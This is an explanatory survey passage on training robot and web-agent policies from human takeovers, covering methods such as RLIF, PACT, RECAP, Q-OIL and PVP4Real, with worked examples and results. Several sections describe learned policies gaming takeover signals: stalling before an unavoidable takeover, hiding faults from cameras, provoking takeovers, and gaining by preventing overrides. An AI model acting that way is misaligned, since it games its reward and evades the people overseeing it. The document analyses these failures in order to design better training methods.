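Suppose the suspect stretch in the peg episode runs from step 8 to step 11, and the critic's estimates at step 12 are 0.76 for the push and 0.66 for straightening, so A is 0.10. The targets then fall by 0.10 at step 11, 0.037 at step 10, 0.014 at step 9 and 0.005 at step 8. The tilt, which caused the problem, gets the smallest direct correction. The one-step update also passes the later corrections back to it, so if the policy would repeat its actions, the tilt's value drops from 0.62 to 0.48, although the correct value for a policy that cannot straighten the peg is 0.

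PACT does nothing if the critic already ranks the two actions correctly. With the push at 0.50 and straightening at 0.66, A is 0, and the tilt keeps its undeserved 0.41. So the method corrects a wrong ranking but can leave values too high. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which uses successful human experience as a further guide to value, points out that a critic can also undervalue human actions even when it ranks them correctly.

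PACT also trains the policy directly, moving its action at each takeover towards the human's and away from the one the human replaced.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on a real arm:

| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a block | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| Picking up a toy banana | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Moving an aubergine to a plate | 55.0% | 70.0% |
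| Moving a part from one peg to another | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% |

The takeover rate during training fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time fell from 81 minutes to 63. PACT did better on every task, though the last task accounts for much of the average gain. Without it, the averages would be 70.0% and 87.5%. HIL-SERL was the only other method tested, and it did far worse here than in its developers' own experiments, which used different robots and tasks.

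A smaller experiment on block insertion tested the two parts of the method by removing each in turn. After 30 minutes, the full version succeeded in 90% of trials, the version without the policy's extra training in 80%, and the version without the critic's correction in 60%. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that correcting credit helps.

Liu and colleagues also compared the critics' values on the suspect steps with the recorded returns. HIL-SERL's estimates were higher than the returns on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. PACT's were lower, by 0.042 to 0.152, and on four tasks they were further from the returns than HIL-SERL's. But the recorded return includes the rescue, so a critic that gave the tilt 0.54 would have no error by this measure. HIL-SERL's estimates exceeded even these returns, which the rescues had already raised, and this shows that credit does reach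 the steps before a takeover. The check cannot show whether PACT's lower values are right, because that depends on how the policy would have done without help.

The correction discards part of the return on every step that the progress model flags, including any that were sound. On average, the model seems to flag the right places. The arm's direction of motion differed from that of the closest demonstration by 64 to 83 degrees in flagged stretches, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may fail on tasks with repeated motions or where progress naturally goes backwards. PACT also relies on the human's action being better than the policy's, but in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study it often wasn't.

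### Crediting the policy's last segment

A recording that shows who was in control allows a simpler rule. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called HABC, which uses the outcome of a mixed episode only for the policy's final segment, after the last handback. In the peg episode, steps 16 to 20 get the label "success", while steps 1 to 11 and the human's steps get no outcome label. The policy still learns to copy the human's steps.

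For each state, the critic estimates p, the probability that the policy will succeed, and the number of steps left before success. It learns p from labelled successes and failures, and the number of steps only from successful segments, including human ones. Fang and colleagues separate the two estimates because a policy that nearly always succeeds still needs to learn which actions waste time.

The policy then trains by weighted behaviour cloning. Failed attempts by the policy get a weight of 0, and successful policy steps get

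g = 1 + tanh( (1 − p) · A_v + p · A_e )

A_v is the change in the log-odds of success over the step. A_e is the number of steps by which the action shortened the remaining task, minus the one step it took. The tanh keeps the weight g between 0 and 2. g depends mostly on whether the action improved the chances of success when success is doubtful, and mostly on speed when success is likely. With p at 0.9 and no change in the odds, an action that brings the finish two steps closer gets a weight of 1.72, and one that makes no progress gets 0.28.

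Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot that handled soft objects. The starting policy was a version of π0.5 trained on 200 demonstrations per task. Each figure comes from 50 trials:

| Task | Starting policy | HABC, same training budget as other methods | HABC, best checkpoint after more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipping a marker into a pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Opening a paper bag and inserting a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
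| Packing three items into a snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The middle column is the fair comparison, and HABC had the highest success rate on all three tasks. The last column reflects more data, a critic that also weights the human's steps, and choosing the best checkpoint. A policy trained on an even mix of demonstrations and takeovers, with none of the policy's own steps included, did worse than the starting policy on two of the tasks.

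These experiments do not show how much the credit rule contributes. Fang and colleagues tested a version without the estimate of remaining steps, but none that kept both estimates and labelled whole episodes. Their operators also took over in about half of the failing attempts and completed the task themselves. Those episodes seem to have no final policy segment, so the rule would remove their outcomes from the data. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about episodes like the peg's, where the policy finishes the job after a handback.

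Removing these outcomes discards evidence that the policy got into trouble. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts go wrong and the operator rescues 30 of them. The labelled episodes are then 40 successes and 30 failures, a success rate of 57%, although the policy alone would have succeeded 40% of the time. The estimate p is therefore likely to be too high, particularly where operators tend to step in.

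Not intervening in the other half of the failing attempts partly makes up for this. Those episodes show what happens after a mistake when nobody helps, which is the information a critic trained on prompt rescues lacks, but somebody has to clear up the 30 resulting failures.

### Comparing an action with what usually follows

The remaining approach counts rescues towards the value of a state, then judges each action by whether the situation got better or worse. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, developed RECAP, a method of this kind, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Each step has a reward of −1, success ends the episode with 0, and failure ends it with a large penalty. In a successful episode, the return from any step is therefore minus the number of steps left. The tilt in the peg episode has a return of −12, with the rescue counted in full.

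A value function V learns the average return from similar states over all the data, whether a human or a policy was acting. RECAP then calculates each action's advantage:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + V(state after N steps) − V(state now)

Suppose that N is 4 and that an upright peg at step 8 usually needs 8 more steps, so its value is −8. A tilted peg at step 12 has a value of −20, because some earlier attempts with a tilted peg failed or took a long time. The tilt's advantage is −4 − 20 + 8, or −16, so it counts as a bad action even though this episode succeeded. If people had always rescued tilted pegs quickly, the value at step 12 would be about −8 and the advantage only −4. Prompt rescues therefore still make the mistake look less serious, but do not hide it completely.

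The policy learns from all the steps, good and bad. A short text label marks each step's advantage as positive, meaning above a threshold for the task, or negative. When the robot runs, the label is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that went with that label in training. The tilt stays in the training data as an example of a negative action.

RECAP makes an exception for human corrections, labeling them all positive whatever the value function's estimate. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections. But they also write that taking over is disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality, so they rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice for finer improvements.

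RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same policy before it practised on the robot. For assembling boxes, each round of training used 600 attempts by the policy alone and 360 with takeovers, and successful attempts per hour doubled after two rounds. But a T-shirt task improved by 50% without any takeovers. These results show that the overall method works, but they provide little evidence about how well it handles mixed episodes.

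RECAP gives a slightly good action and an excellent one the same label, so it discards the size of the advantage. It also treats all corrections as equally good, and its value function cannot separate the policy's contribution from the human's.

*ROVE* changes the last two of these. In its humanoid experiments, the operators' first movements after a takeover were often hesitant, so the method uses the critic to evaluate human actions too. Human and policy actions alike get a positive label only if their advantage is in the top 30%. The rewards are the same as RECAP's, with an extra penalty of −500 when the operator stops fumbling and starts to make progress. If that happens at step 13 of the peg episode, the return from the tilt is −511, while the return from step 14 is −6. The penalty keeps credit for the success from reaching the tilt, much as ReIL's cut does.

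Clumsy takeovers and failed attempts would also drag down an average of all outcomes, and make a recoverable state look hopeless. *ROVE* therefore uses optimistic value estimation. Its loss is

weight · (target − V)²

where the weight is τ if the target is above the current estimate and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ at 0.5, V settles at the average. Suppose that half of the attempts from some state are worth −10 and half −50. The average is −30, but with τ at 0.9, V settles at −14, close to the better outcome. The target adds up the rewards over the next 16 steps and then uses the critic's estimate.

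The critic estimates the value of a state without an action as input, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. In one example, a critic trained without these videos overestimated the value of a state in which the robot had only partly erased a whiteboard, and adding the videos reduced the error.

Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. *ROVE* also did better on average than the team's version of RECAP, which used the same robot data and rewards. The two differ in how the critic learns and in whether all human steps after the fumbling count as positive, so the comparison does not show which change mattered more.

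An optimistic critic discards information about how often things go wrong. If a tilted peg can be recovered in one of five attempts, the critic will assign that state a value closer to success than the odds justify. This overestimation is a greater risk if the penalty comes too early, because the critic then gives more weight to the luckiest outcomes among steps where the operator was still fumbling.

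The penalty is also imprecise. It lowers the advantage of every action in the 16 steps before it, including the seven sound steps before the tilt in the peg episode. Sixteen steps is a much smaller part of a real episode, but the length still seems to matter. When the team extended the penalty to 50 steps, success at erasing the whiteboard fell from 80% to 65%.

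## Turning takeovers into rewards and penalties

Rewards are hard to write for some tasks. A program can use a camera to check that a peg is in its hole, but scoring how well a robot has unfolded a cloth or how considerately a car drives is much harder. The person watching already judges these things, and each takeover records one of those judgments. Several methods therefore convert takeovers into rewards or penalties that replace or supplement the task reward.

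### A penalty on the step before a takeover

RLIF is the simplest of these methods. It gives a reward of −1 to the policy's last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, with no task reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on all the steps, both the policy's and the human's.

Luo and colleagues observe that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while one trained to avoid takeovers learns to stay out of such situations.

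In the peg episode, step 11 earns −1. With γ at 0.95, the return from the mistake at step 8 is −0.95³, or about −0.86. If the policy had kept the peg upright and nobody had stepped in, the return would have been 0. The returns for the two actions therefore differ by 0.86, whereas under the task reward they differed by only 0.12 because of the rescue. Success earns nothing here, so reaching it at step 20 does not offset the penalty.

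The penalty also lowers the return of steps before anything went wrong. The return from step 7, for example, is −0.95⁴, or −0.81. The learner can only tell good steps from bad ones by comparing episodes. An upright peg at step 7 often leads to no takeover, so its average return rises towards 0, while a tilted peg keeps leading to takeovers.

### What the theorem assumes

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The limit involves the two policies that make up their simulated supervisor. One, π_exp, steers after a takeover. The other, π_ref, is the standard by which the supervisor judges the robot. If V* is the value of the best policy under the true task reward, then

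V* − V(RLIF policy) ≤ min( V* − V(π_ref), V* − V(π_exp) ) + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

The same analysis gives DAgger a limit that depends only on the steering:

V* − V(DAgger policy) ≤ V* − V(π_exp) + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse an action has to be before the person objects, and ε is how often the learned policy's action differs from that of π_exp or π_ref, whichever it differs from more often.

As an invented example, suppose the person's steering falls 0.40 short of the best policy, but their standard of judgment falls 0.05 short. With δ at 0.02, ε at 0.5 and γ at 0.95, the last term is 0.2. The RLIF policy can then be at most 0.25 short, and the DAgger policy at most 0.60 short. In theory, then, someone who steers badly but judges well can still train a good policy with RLIF.

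The theorem needs strong assumptions. The person has to take over more than half the time when an action is worse than the standard by more than δ, and less than half the time otherwise. The person's own steering must never warrant a takeover. The analysis also assumes that the value of π_ref is known and that the learner finds a policy with the highest possible takeover reward. If takeovers track every loss of future task reward this reliably, they already more or less encode the task, so it isn't surprising that avoiding them leads to good performance.

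### Results with weak supervisors

The pen-rotation task shows how much the timing matters. The table gives success rates with simulated supervisors of different skill:

| Supervisor's skill | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88.5% | 42.9% | 73.5% |
| About 40% | 80.9% | 34.1% | 60.0% |
| About 10% | 64.0% | 28.3% | 28.5% |

With the weakest supervisor, RLIF did more than twice as well as HG-DAgger, but it lost this advantage when takeovers came at random.

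RLIF reached 64% with the weakest supervisor, but it also started with 50 expert recordings in its memory, and behaviour cloning without any takeovers reached 54%. That supervisor therefore added about ten percentage points, and the results varied widely between runs. HG-DAgger's simulated supervisor followed a different rule, taking over when its action differed enough from the policy's, so the gap between the methods partly reflects better-timed takeovers.

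In another test, Luo and colleagues varied the quality of the supervisor's judgment. On a simulated walking robot, a supervisor who steered very badly but judged well produced a score of 103, on a scale where a strong reference policy scores 100. The score fell to 67 with a mediocre judge and to 34 with a poor one.

A human operator then trained a real arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of trials after seven rounds. So the method can work with a real person, at least on episodes of five seconds or less.

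### When avoiding takeovers is not doing the task

The obvious objection to RLIF is that it trains the policy to avoid takeovers rather than to do the task. The two goals match only if the person takes over whenever the task is going badly.

If a person takes over only to prevent damage, a robot that holds still gets a return of 0, the highest RLIF allows, and so does a robot that finishes the job. Discounting also raises the return of a policy that postpones a takeover it can't avoid. A penalty three steps away counts as −0.86 and one 20 steps away as −0.36, so a policy that has already tilted the peg gains by stalling. The penalty is −1 whether the person straightens the peg in four steps or has to finish the whole assembly.

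People also react only to what they can see. If the gripper scratches the part where no camera is pointing, nobody takes over, and training may come to favour hidden faults over visible ones. Langlois and Everitt's analysis applies here, because a learner that loses reward through overrides can gain by preventing them. RLIF creates that incentive on purpose. A driver may also take over for reasons unrelated to the policy, so Kendall and colleagues let their driver delete such episodes.

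Adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best. In their proof, Luo and colleagues use a reward of 1 for each step without a takeover, because it differs from RLIF's reward only by a constant. This makes no difference if episodes never end. But if an episode ends at success, a policy that earns 1 for every step without a takeover would do better never to finish.

How serious these problems are depends on the supervisor. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, people took over when progress stalled, so a policy that kept the arm still would soon have been penalized. A safety driver in no hurry might let a slow car continue for an hour without taking over, and the policy would receive no penalty.

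### Labelling the critic directly

An older group of methods, developed mainly in driving simulators, also uses no task reward. These methods train the critic with assigned values for certain actions instead of giving rewards.

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) record both the human's action and the one the policy would have taken. At every step of a takeover, training raises the critic's estimate for the human's action and lowers its estimate for the policy's. A reward-free one-step update then passes these values back to earlier steps.

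On its own, this invites trouble. Human actions now have high values, so a policy can gain by provoking takeovers, for example by driving off the road whenever it is near the edge. Policies trained this way failed when no human was there to help. Li and colleagues therefore added a cost for each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the policy's action and the human's)

The penalty applies only at the first step of the takeover, and a separate critic predicts future penalties. In the peg episode, the penalty would be 0 if the policy's action at step 12 pointed the same way as the person's, 1 if the two were at right angles and 2 if they were opposite.

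The angle matters because people react late. By the time they take over, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat penalty of 1 would punish the correction. The flat penalty did worse in the team's tests. RLIF has this weakness because it always applies a penalty of 1 to the step before a takeover.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a simpler version, first published in 2023. At each step of a takeover, the critic's estimate should be 1 for the human's action a_h and −1 for the policy's action a_p:

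loss = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_p) + 1)²

All other steps get their values from the one-step update, again without a reward.

Using +1 and −1 as ordinary rewards causes problems. If the policy's action during a takeover gets a reward of −1, the critic has no target to learn from, because the robot never executes that action and the next state is unknown. The human's steps can be given a reward of +1, but when Peng and colleagues tried this, the policy learned to misbehave constantly because this kept the human in control.

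Labels reduce this problem because, unlike rewards, they aren't summed over steps. If each human step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.95, the value at the moment of the takeover is 3.7 for a four-step takeover and 20 for one that never ends. With a label of 1, the value stays at 1 however long the person is in control.

The problem may not disappear completely, though. Once the policy has learned to straighten the peg at step 12, the one-step update gives the tilt at step 8 a value of 0.95⁴, or 0.81. An episode in which the peg stays upright contains no labels, so on its own it gives the right action a value of 0. In practice, a neural network will also assign high values to ordinary steps that look like the human's, which should help. But with the labels alone, the policy could still learn to prefer mistakes it can fix.

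Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) applied the method to real robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their version, PVP4Real, adds a behaviour-cloning loss on the human's actions. They used it to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, with no task reward. Each run used 2,000 steps, about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes.

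The delivery robot had to travel along a corridor using colour and depth images. It avoided people walking around it in 90% of trials, compared with 45% for a cloned policy trained on the same amount of human data. It moved straight down an empty corridor in every trial, while the cloned policy did so in 25%. The four-legged robot learned to follow a person. Although nobody had demonstrated a sharp turn, it kept up with sharp turns in all 20 trials, but the cloned policy failed every time.

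These results are impressive for such short training, but the only other method tested on the real robots was behaviour cloning, which learned from complete demonstrations. Corrections from awkward states may therefore explain much of the difference. In simulation, though, PVP4Real needed less expert help than the version without the cloning loss.

### A bonus for the human's steps

Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, also rewards the human's steps, but only with a small bonus added to the task reward. The bonus steers the policy towards the states and actions the person chose without requiring it to copy them exactly. This suits their finding that people's corrections are often clumsy but still point in a useful direction.

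A single critic would repeat the mistake that Peng and colleagues ran into. In the peg episode, suppose that each of the four human steps earns a bonus of 0.1. The return from the tilt at step 8 is then

0.95¹² + 0.1 · (0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵ + 0.95⁶ + 0.95⁷) ≈ 0.54 + 0.30 = 0.84

Keeping the peg upright is still worth 0.66, so the policy would learn to tilt it. In this example, tilting becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds about 0.04.

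Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

task critic's target = task reward + γ · Q_task(next state, policy's next action)

optimistic critic's target = task reward + bonus + γ · Q_task(next state, policy's next action)

The policy chooses actions using the optimistic critic. Because both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, each bonus counts only at the step where it was earned. The value of straightening the peg at step 12 rises from 0.66 to 0.76, while the value of the tilt at step 8 stays at 0.54. That 0.54 still includes undeserved credit for the rescue, which the second critic does not remove.

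The team tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. As the bonus grew, the success rate hardly changed with two critics but fell with one. In a small grid world, the single critic spread the bonus to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching its goal.

When four people trained six methods on simulated arms, Q-OIL also did best. On a real arm, with one person supervising three tasks, its success rates were 10–50% higher than the other methods', and it took almost 30% less human effort.

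The most informative comparison comes from two tasks in which a two-armed robot started with a pretrained policy. It compared the method with an otherwise identical version whose bonus was zero. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten trials with the bonus and in three without it. The share of training steps under human control fell from 25.2% to 18.1% on the first task and from 23.8% to 10.7% on the second. The samples are small, but the bonus seems to help with the hardest part of a task.

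### Why RLIF failed with other people

In the test of six methods with four people, RLIF failed to learn either task within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. This seems to conflict with the perfect score on peg insertion.

The amount of robot time is probably not the main reason. The real arm made ten moves per second, so 20 minutes of training allowed at most 12,000 steps, and fewer with pauses. But its episodes lasted at most 50 steps, while those on the longer of Teegavarapu and colleagues' tasks could take about 400. In a long episode, the learner has to work out which of many more steps led to a single penalty.

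The supervisors also behaved differently. Luo and colleagues' operator took over when the policy seemed to be acting suboptimally, which is close to what the theorem assumes. The four participants supervised much as people had in the earlier study, where takeovers followed a period of stalled or falling progress. A penalty after such a period applies to both good and bad steps, and the learner needs many episodes to tell them apart. In RLIF's main simulations, the learner had 500 episodes and a supervisor who usually intervened immediately after a bad action.

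So the two results are compatible. RLIF seems to work when episodes are short and the person reacts quickly, and to learn slowly otherwise. Neither team varied episode length and reaction time separately, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Part of the gap may also come from the implementation, since researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's.

### Adding a small penalty to the task reward

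A takeover penalty is less risky if the task reward still defines success. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) combine the two on a robot arm. They freeze a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and train a second policy that adds a correction to each of the frozen policy's actions.

Success earns a reward of 10, and failure brings a penalty of 2. The last three policy steps before a takeover also receive penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, with the largest nearest the takeover. In the peg episode, these fall on steps 11, 10 and 9, and the critic passes them back to the tilt at step 8. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the takeover penalties total at most about 0.2, which is too small to cancel the reward for success even in an episode with many takeovers.

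The penalties had a surprisingly large effect for their size. On an easy peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. This is plausibly because a new critic has seen few successes, so even a weak signal about where the trouble starts is noticeable. Copying the human's corrections mattered more, since the policy reached only 20% success without it.

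On two cable-routing tasks, Res-HIL succeeded in 88% and 100% of trials and HIL-SERL in none. This is partly because Res-HIL's frozen policy could already do the tasks 46% and 70% of the time on its own, while HIL-SERL had to learn the whole task. On a lid-insertion task, the team also considered how the robot succeeded. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts, so the team counted those trials as failures. This lowered its success rate to 84%, compared with 100% for Res-HIL.

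### Using corrections to set limits

Corrections can also restrict which actions the policy considers. *ReF-HIL* combines such a restriction with two changes to the critic.

A separate learner first trains on successful human experience, proposes a reference action for each state, and estimates its value. Training raises the main critic's estimate for that action if it is lower than the reference estimate, but leaves a higher one unchanged because the robot may have found a better way to continue. This is meant to prevent the undervaluing that a method like PACT can leave behind.

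The other change lowers the values of up to ten policy steps before a takeover until they fall below the value of the reference action. In the peg episode, this covers steps 2 to 11, six of which were sound, so like other fixed windows, it can penalize good actions.

The restriction, called a fence, marks out a region around the actions people have taken in similar states. Inside the fence, the policy follows the critic, with no penalty for differing from the human. Outside it, training pulls the policy back towards the reference action.

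On five real tasks, the final policies succeeded in 92–100% of trials. HG-DAgger succeeded in 87% of trials on the easiest task but only 5% on the two hardest. The changes to the critic helped on every task. The fence helped on four, but on gear assembly the robot succeeded more often without it (100% of trials instead of 95%) and finished in about half the time. People's corrections on that task may have been too inconsistent to define a useful region.

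*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) deals with inconsistency by treating each dimension of an action separately. Someone straightening a peg may always turn the wrist by nearly the same angle but push down with varying force, so the angle is a reliable guide but the force is not.

A model learns to predict how a person would correct the proposal of a frozen, pretrained policy, and how much such corrections vary. The new policy then maximises the task value under the condition

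average over dimensions of ( (policy's action − predicted correction)² ÷ variance of corrections ) ≤ 0.3

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 for the wrist angle and 0.5 for the force. A difference of 0.1 contributes 1 to the average for the angle but only 0.04 for the force, so the policy has to follow the person's angle closely and can choose the force mostly by its effect on the task. A smaller penalty also keeps the policy near the frozen policy's proposal.

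BEE averaged 91.2% success over three real tasks and one simulated task, up from 38.8% for the frozen policy. RLT, which uses corrections without separating the dimensions, reached 57.5% with the same amount of robot data. The largest gain was in hanging up a snack packet, where the frozen policy never succeeded and BEE reached 85%. When the team replaced the separate limits with a single limit for the whole action, performance fell sharply on that task but stayed the same on plugging in a phone charger.

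BEE learns from the person's actions but makes no direct use of their timing. In the peg episode, it would learn from steps 12 to 15 how to straighten the peg, but it would not mark step 8 as the mistake. Res-HIL and ReF-HIL penalise the steps before a takeover, but they risk penalising some steps that weren't mistakes.

### How much weight a takeover should get

A method that combines a task reward with a takeover signal must put both on one scale. In the earlier choice between a fast and a careful peg move, the careful move scores higher only if the penalty for a takeover is more than an eighth of the penalty for a failure. But the takeover penalty can also be too large. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1, each takeover carries a penalty of p, and an untrained policy needs a takeover in 90% of attempts and succeeds 95% of the time with help. An attempt then earns 0.95 − 0.9p on average.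 Once p exceeds about 1.06, this is less than the zero the policy would earn by holding still, provided that the person leaves an idle robot alone. When the policy improves and needs help in only 10% of attempts, that upper limit rises to 9.5. A penalty that would be safe late in training can therefore lead an untrained policy to stop attempting the task.

On this scale, the penalty for a takeover in Res-HIL is about 0.01. That is too small to make the policy choose the careful move, so the penalty hints at where mistakes happen but hardly changes which behaviour is best. This is a sensible use of an unreliable signal, but it doesn't stop a policy from relying on human takeovers to correct its mistakes.

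When a takeover earns a bonus, its length also matters. Q-OIL's usual bonus is 0.025 per step, and the reward for success is 1. With the team's discount of 0.99, a single critic would value a 100-step takeover at about 1.6, more than completing the task. The second critic makes the bonus much easier to set because the bonus never accumulates across steps.

As takeovers become rare, RLIF loses its learning signal. If the person is content with an insertion that takes 30 seconds, every step earns 0, so the critic isn't trained to rate a ten-second insertion higher. A discounted task reward would still favour the faster insertion.

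Q-OIL's bonus fades because the learner samples evenly from all recorded steps, and human steps make up a shrinking share of them. This can be slow. If the human controls 2,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, their share only falls from 40% to 20%. The method's cloning term doesn't fade, because it has a fixed weight and samples the human's steps separately. PVP4Real goes further and takes half of every training batch from human steps, however few there are, so old corrections keep influencing a policy that may no longer need them.

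*ReF-HIL* tests how such lasting influence can hurt performance. Two versions of a policy were trained on a cable-routing task, one with an added penalty for differing from the reference action, weighted equally with the task value, and one without it. Both versions soon needed less help. But after about 70 minutes, the version with the penalty succeeded in 45% of attempts and still needed a human for 11.3% of the steps, while the version without it succeeded in 90% and needed no help. Each result comes from one training run, but the pattern makes sense because a policy can't improve much on its teacher while it is penalized for every difference.

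BEE uses a small network to set the weight for each state, raising it where the policy breaks the limit on corrections and lowering it where the policy stays within the limit. In training, the weight stayed near zero in states where the policy already agreed with the predicted correction and remained high in others, so no single weight would have suited both kinds of state. The method still depends on the model that predicts corrections, and Zhao and colleagues note that the model's estimates of consistency are less reliable where people have made few corrections.

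## Takeovers of vehicles and software agents in use

In most of the experiments so far, people took over to train a policy. People also take over in ordinary use, when a driver grabs the wheel or someone stops a web agent from clicking the wrong button. These takeovers could provide a lot of training data, but the people weren't trying to teach anything, and the records often leave out why they stepped in.

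### Three kinds of help for a vehicle

Suppose a self-driving car stops behind a delivery van blocking its lane. A safety driver takes over, steers round the van, and then hands control back to the software. A policy could copy the driver's steering.

A disengagement is a logged event in which the software stopped driving at a certain time and place. The entry may not include the driver's steering or what the software had planned to do. Software can also disengage on its own when it detects a fault, so a count of disengagements may mix human judgments with automatic ones.

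With remote advice, a person in an office looks through the car's cameras and confirms that the van is parked and the car may pass. The car's software still chooses the steering and braking, so the gate g stays at 0 and there is no takeover. A learner could use the answer as a label for the scene, or treat the request as a sign that the software was unsure, but there is no human driving to copy.

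### Learning to avoid disengagements

Developers have mainly used disengagements to find faults and to measure progress, usually by the average distance between them. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used them to train a small wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks. A person followed with a remote control and switched off the robot's autonomy when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again.

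LaND trains a neural network to predict, from the current camera image and a planned series of steering actions, how likely the robot is to be disengaged at each coming step. The robot searches through many possible plans for the one with the lowest total of

P(disengaged at this step) + α · (steering action − desired heading)²

The robot executes the first action of that plan and then plans again. The weight α sets how much the desired direction matters. It was 0 in the experiments because the routes had no junctions, so the robot planned only to avoid disengagements.

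In training, LaND assumes that once the robot is disengaged, it stays disengaged for the rest of the plan. Like the cut in ReIL, this keeps the rescue from improving the score of the actions that led to it. It also penalizes early disengagements more. In a ten-step plan, a disengagement that is certain to happen at step 3 adds 8 to the total penalty, while one at step 9 adds only 2. LaND chose only the robot's direction, so it couldn't avoid disengagements by standing still, as an RLIF policy might.

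The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres. On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, LaND averaged 87.5 metres before a disengagement. Behaviour cloning on the same data, with the last two metres before each disengagement removed, averaged 13.4 metres. The team's version of Kendall and colleagues' method averaged 2.0 metres, but that method was designed to learn from its own driving, and here it was trained only on recordings.

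The gap between LaND and behaviour cloning is large enough to suggest that disengagements are useful for training as well as for finding faults. But nearly all the disengagements had one of three obvious causes, which the person was there to watch for. Drivers on public roads have more varied reasons for taking over, and a car that rarely needs help provides few examples. LaND also makes no use of how the person steered the robot back, while later methods such as PVP4Real do.

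### Pausing a web agent

A web agent is usually a language model that reads a page and chooses what to click or type. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets a user and an agent take turns. The agent highlights and explains its next action on the page, then goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds. The user can also pause the agent, click and type as usual, and press "resume" to hand back control. While the user is in control, the extension records what they do, and a language model translates the recording into the agent's own list of actions so the agent can see what has changed when it resumes.

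Three of the paper's authors tested this on 27 web tasks, using two language models from 2024:

| Who acted | Success | Agent steps per task | Human steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a human | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a human | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Human alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the human took 15% of the steps, and the agent took the final step in about half the tasks. With the weaker model, the human took 47% of the steps, and the pair succeeded less often than a human alone. The authors knew their own tool well, so other users might do worse.

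Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, gave CowPilot to 20 people, who each did 20 tasks. They took an average of 1.6 of 8.7 steps (about 18%) on assigned tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 (about 13%) on tasks they chose themselves. The paper's totals for the whole dataset give a share of 35%, so the true share is uncertain.

Some participants stepped in early and handed back control, others stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and one group hardly ever stepped in. They took over to correct mistakes and break loops, but also to handle awkward menus, or because they only realised what they wanted when they saw the agent choose something else.

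Huq and colleagues then trained a model to predict these takeovers. It was right on 85.3% of test steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no takeover. But it caught 22% of the takeovers, and half of its warnings were correct, compared with 15% for a rule that warns at every step. The team used such predictions to decide when the agent should ask for help. Sixteen people rated the new version 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated CowPilot, though only four of the sixteen had used both.

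This published study used users' takeovers to train only the gate. The agent still chose its clicks in the same way, so the study cannot show whether training on takeovers would make a web agent better at its tasks.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with more ways for the user to step in. The user can edit the agent's written plan, send a message, or take control of its browser. The agent can also ask the user for help, for example with a CAPTCHA. Afterwards, the system can turn the record of the task, including the user's messages, into a plan for next time. This lets the system learn from a mixed episode without retraining the model, but the team did not study how well it works.

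Twelve people tried the system for an hour. Many took over because the agent was slow or had made a mistake, while others wanted to make a decision themselves. One was curious about something outside the task. Several wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there.

In a separate test on 162 questions, help from a simulated user with extra information raised success from 30.3% to 51.9%. The simulated user gave advice and sometimes the final answer but never took control, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of takeovers.

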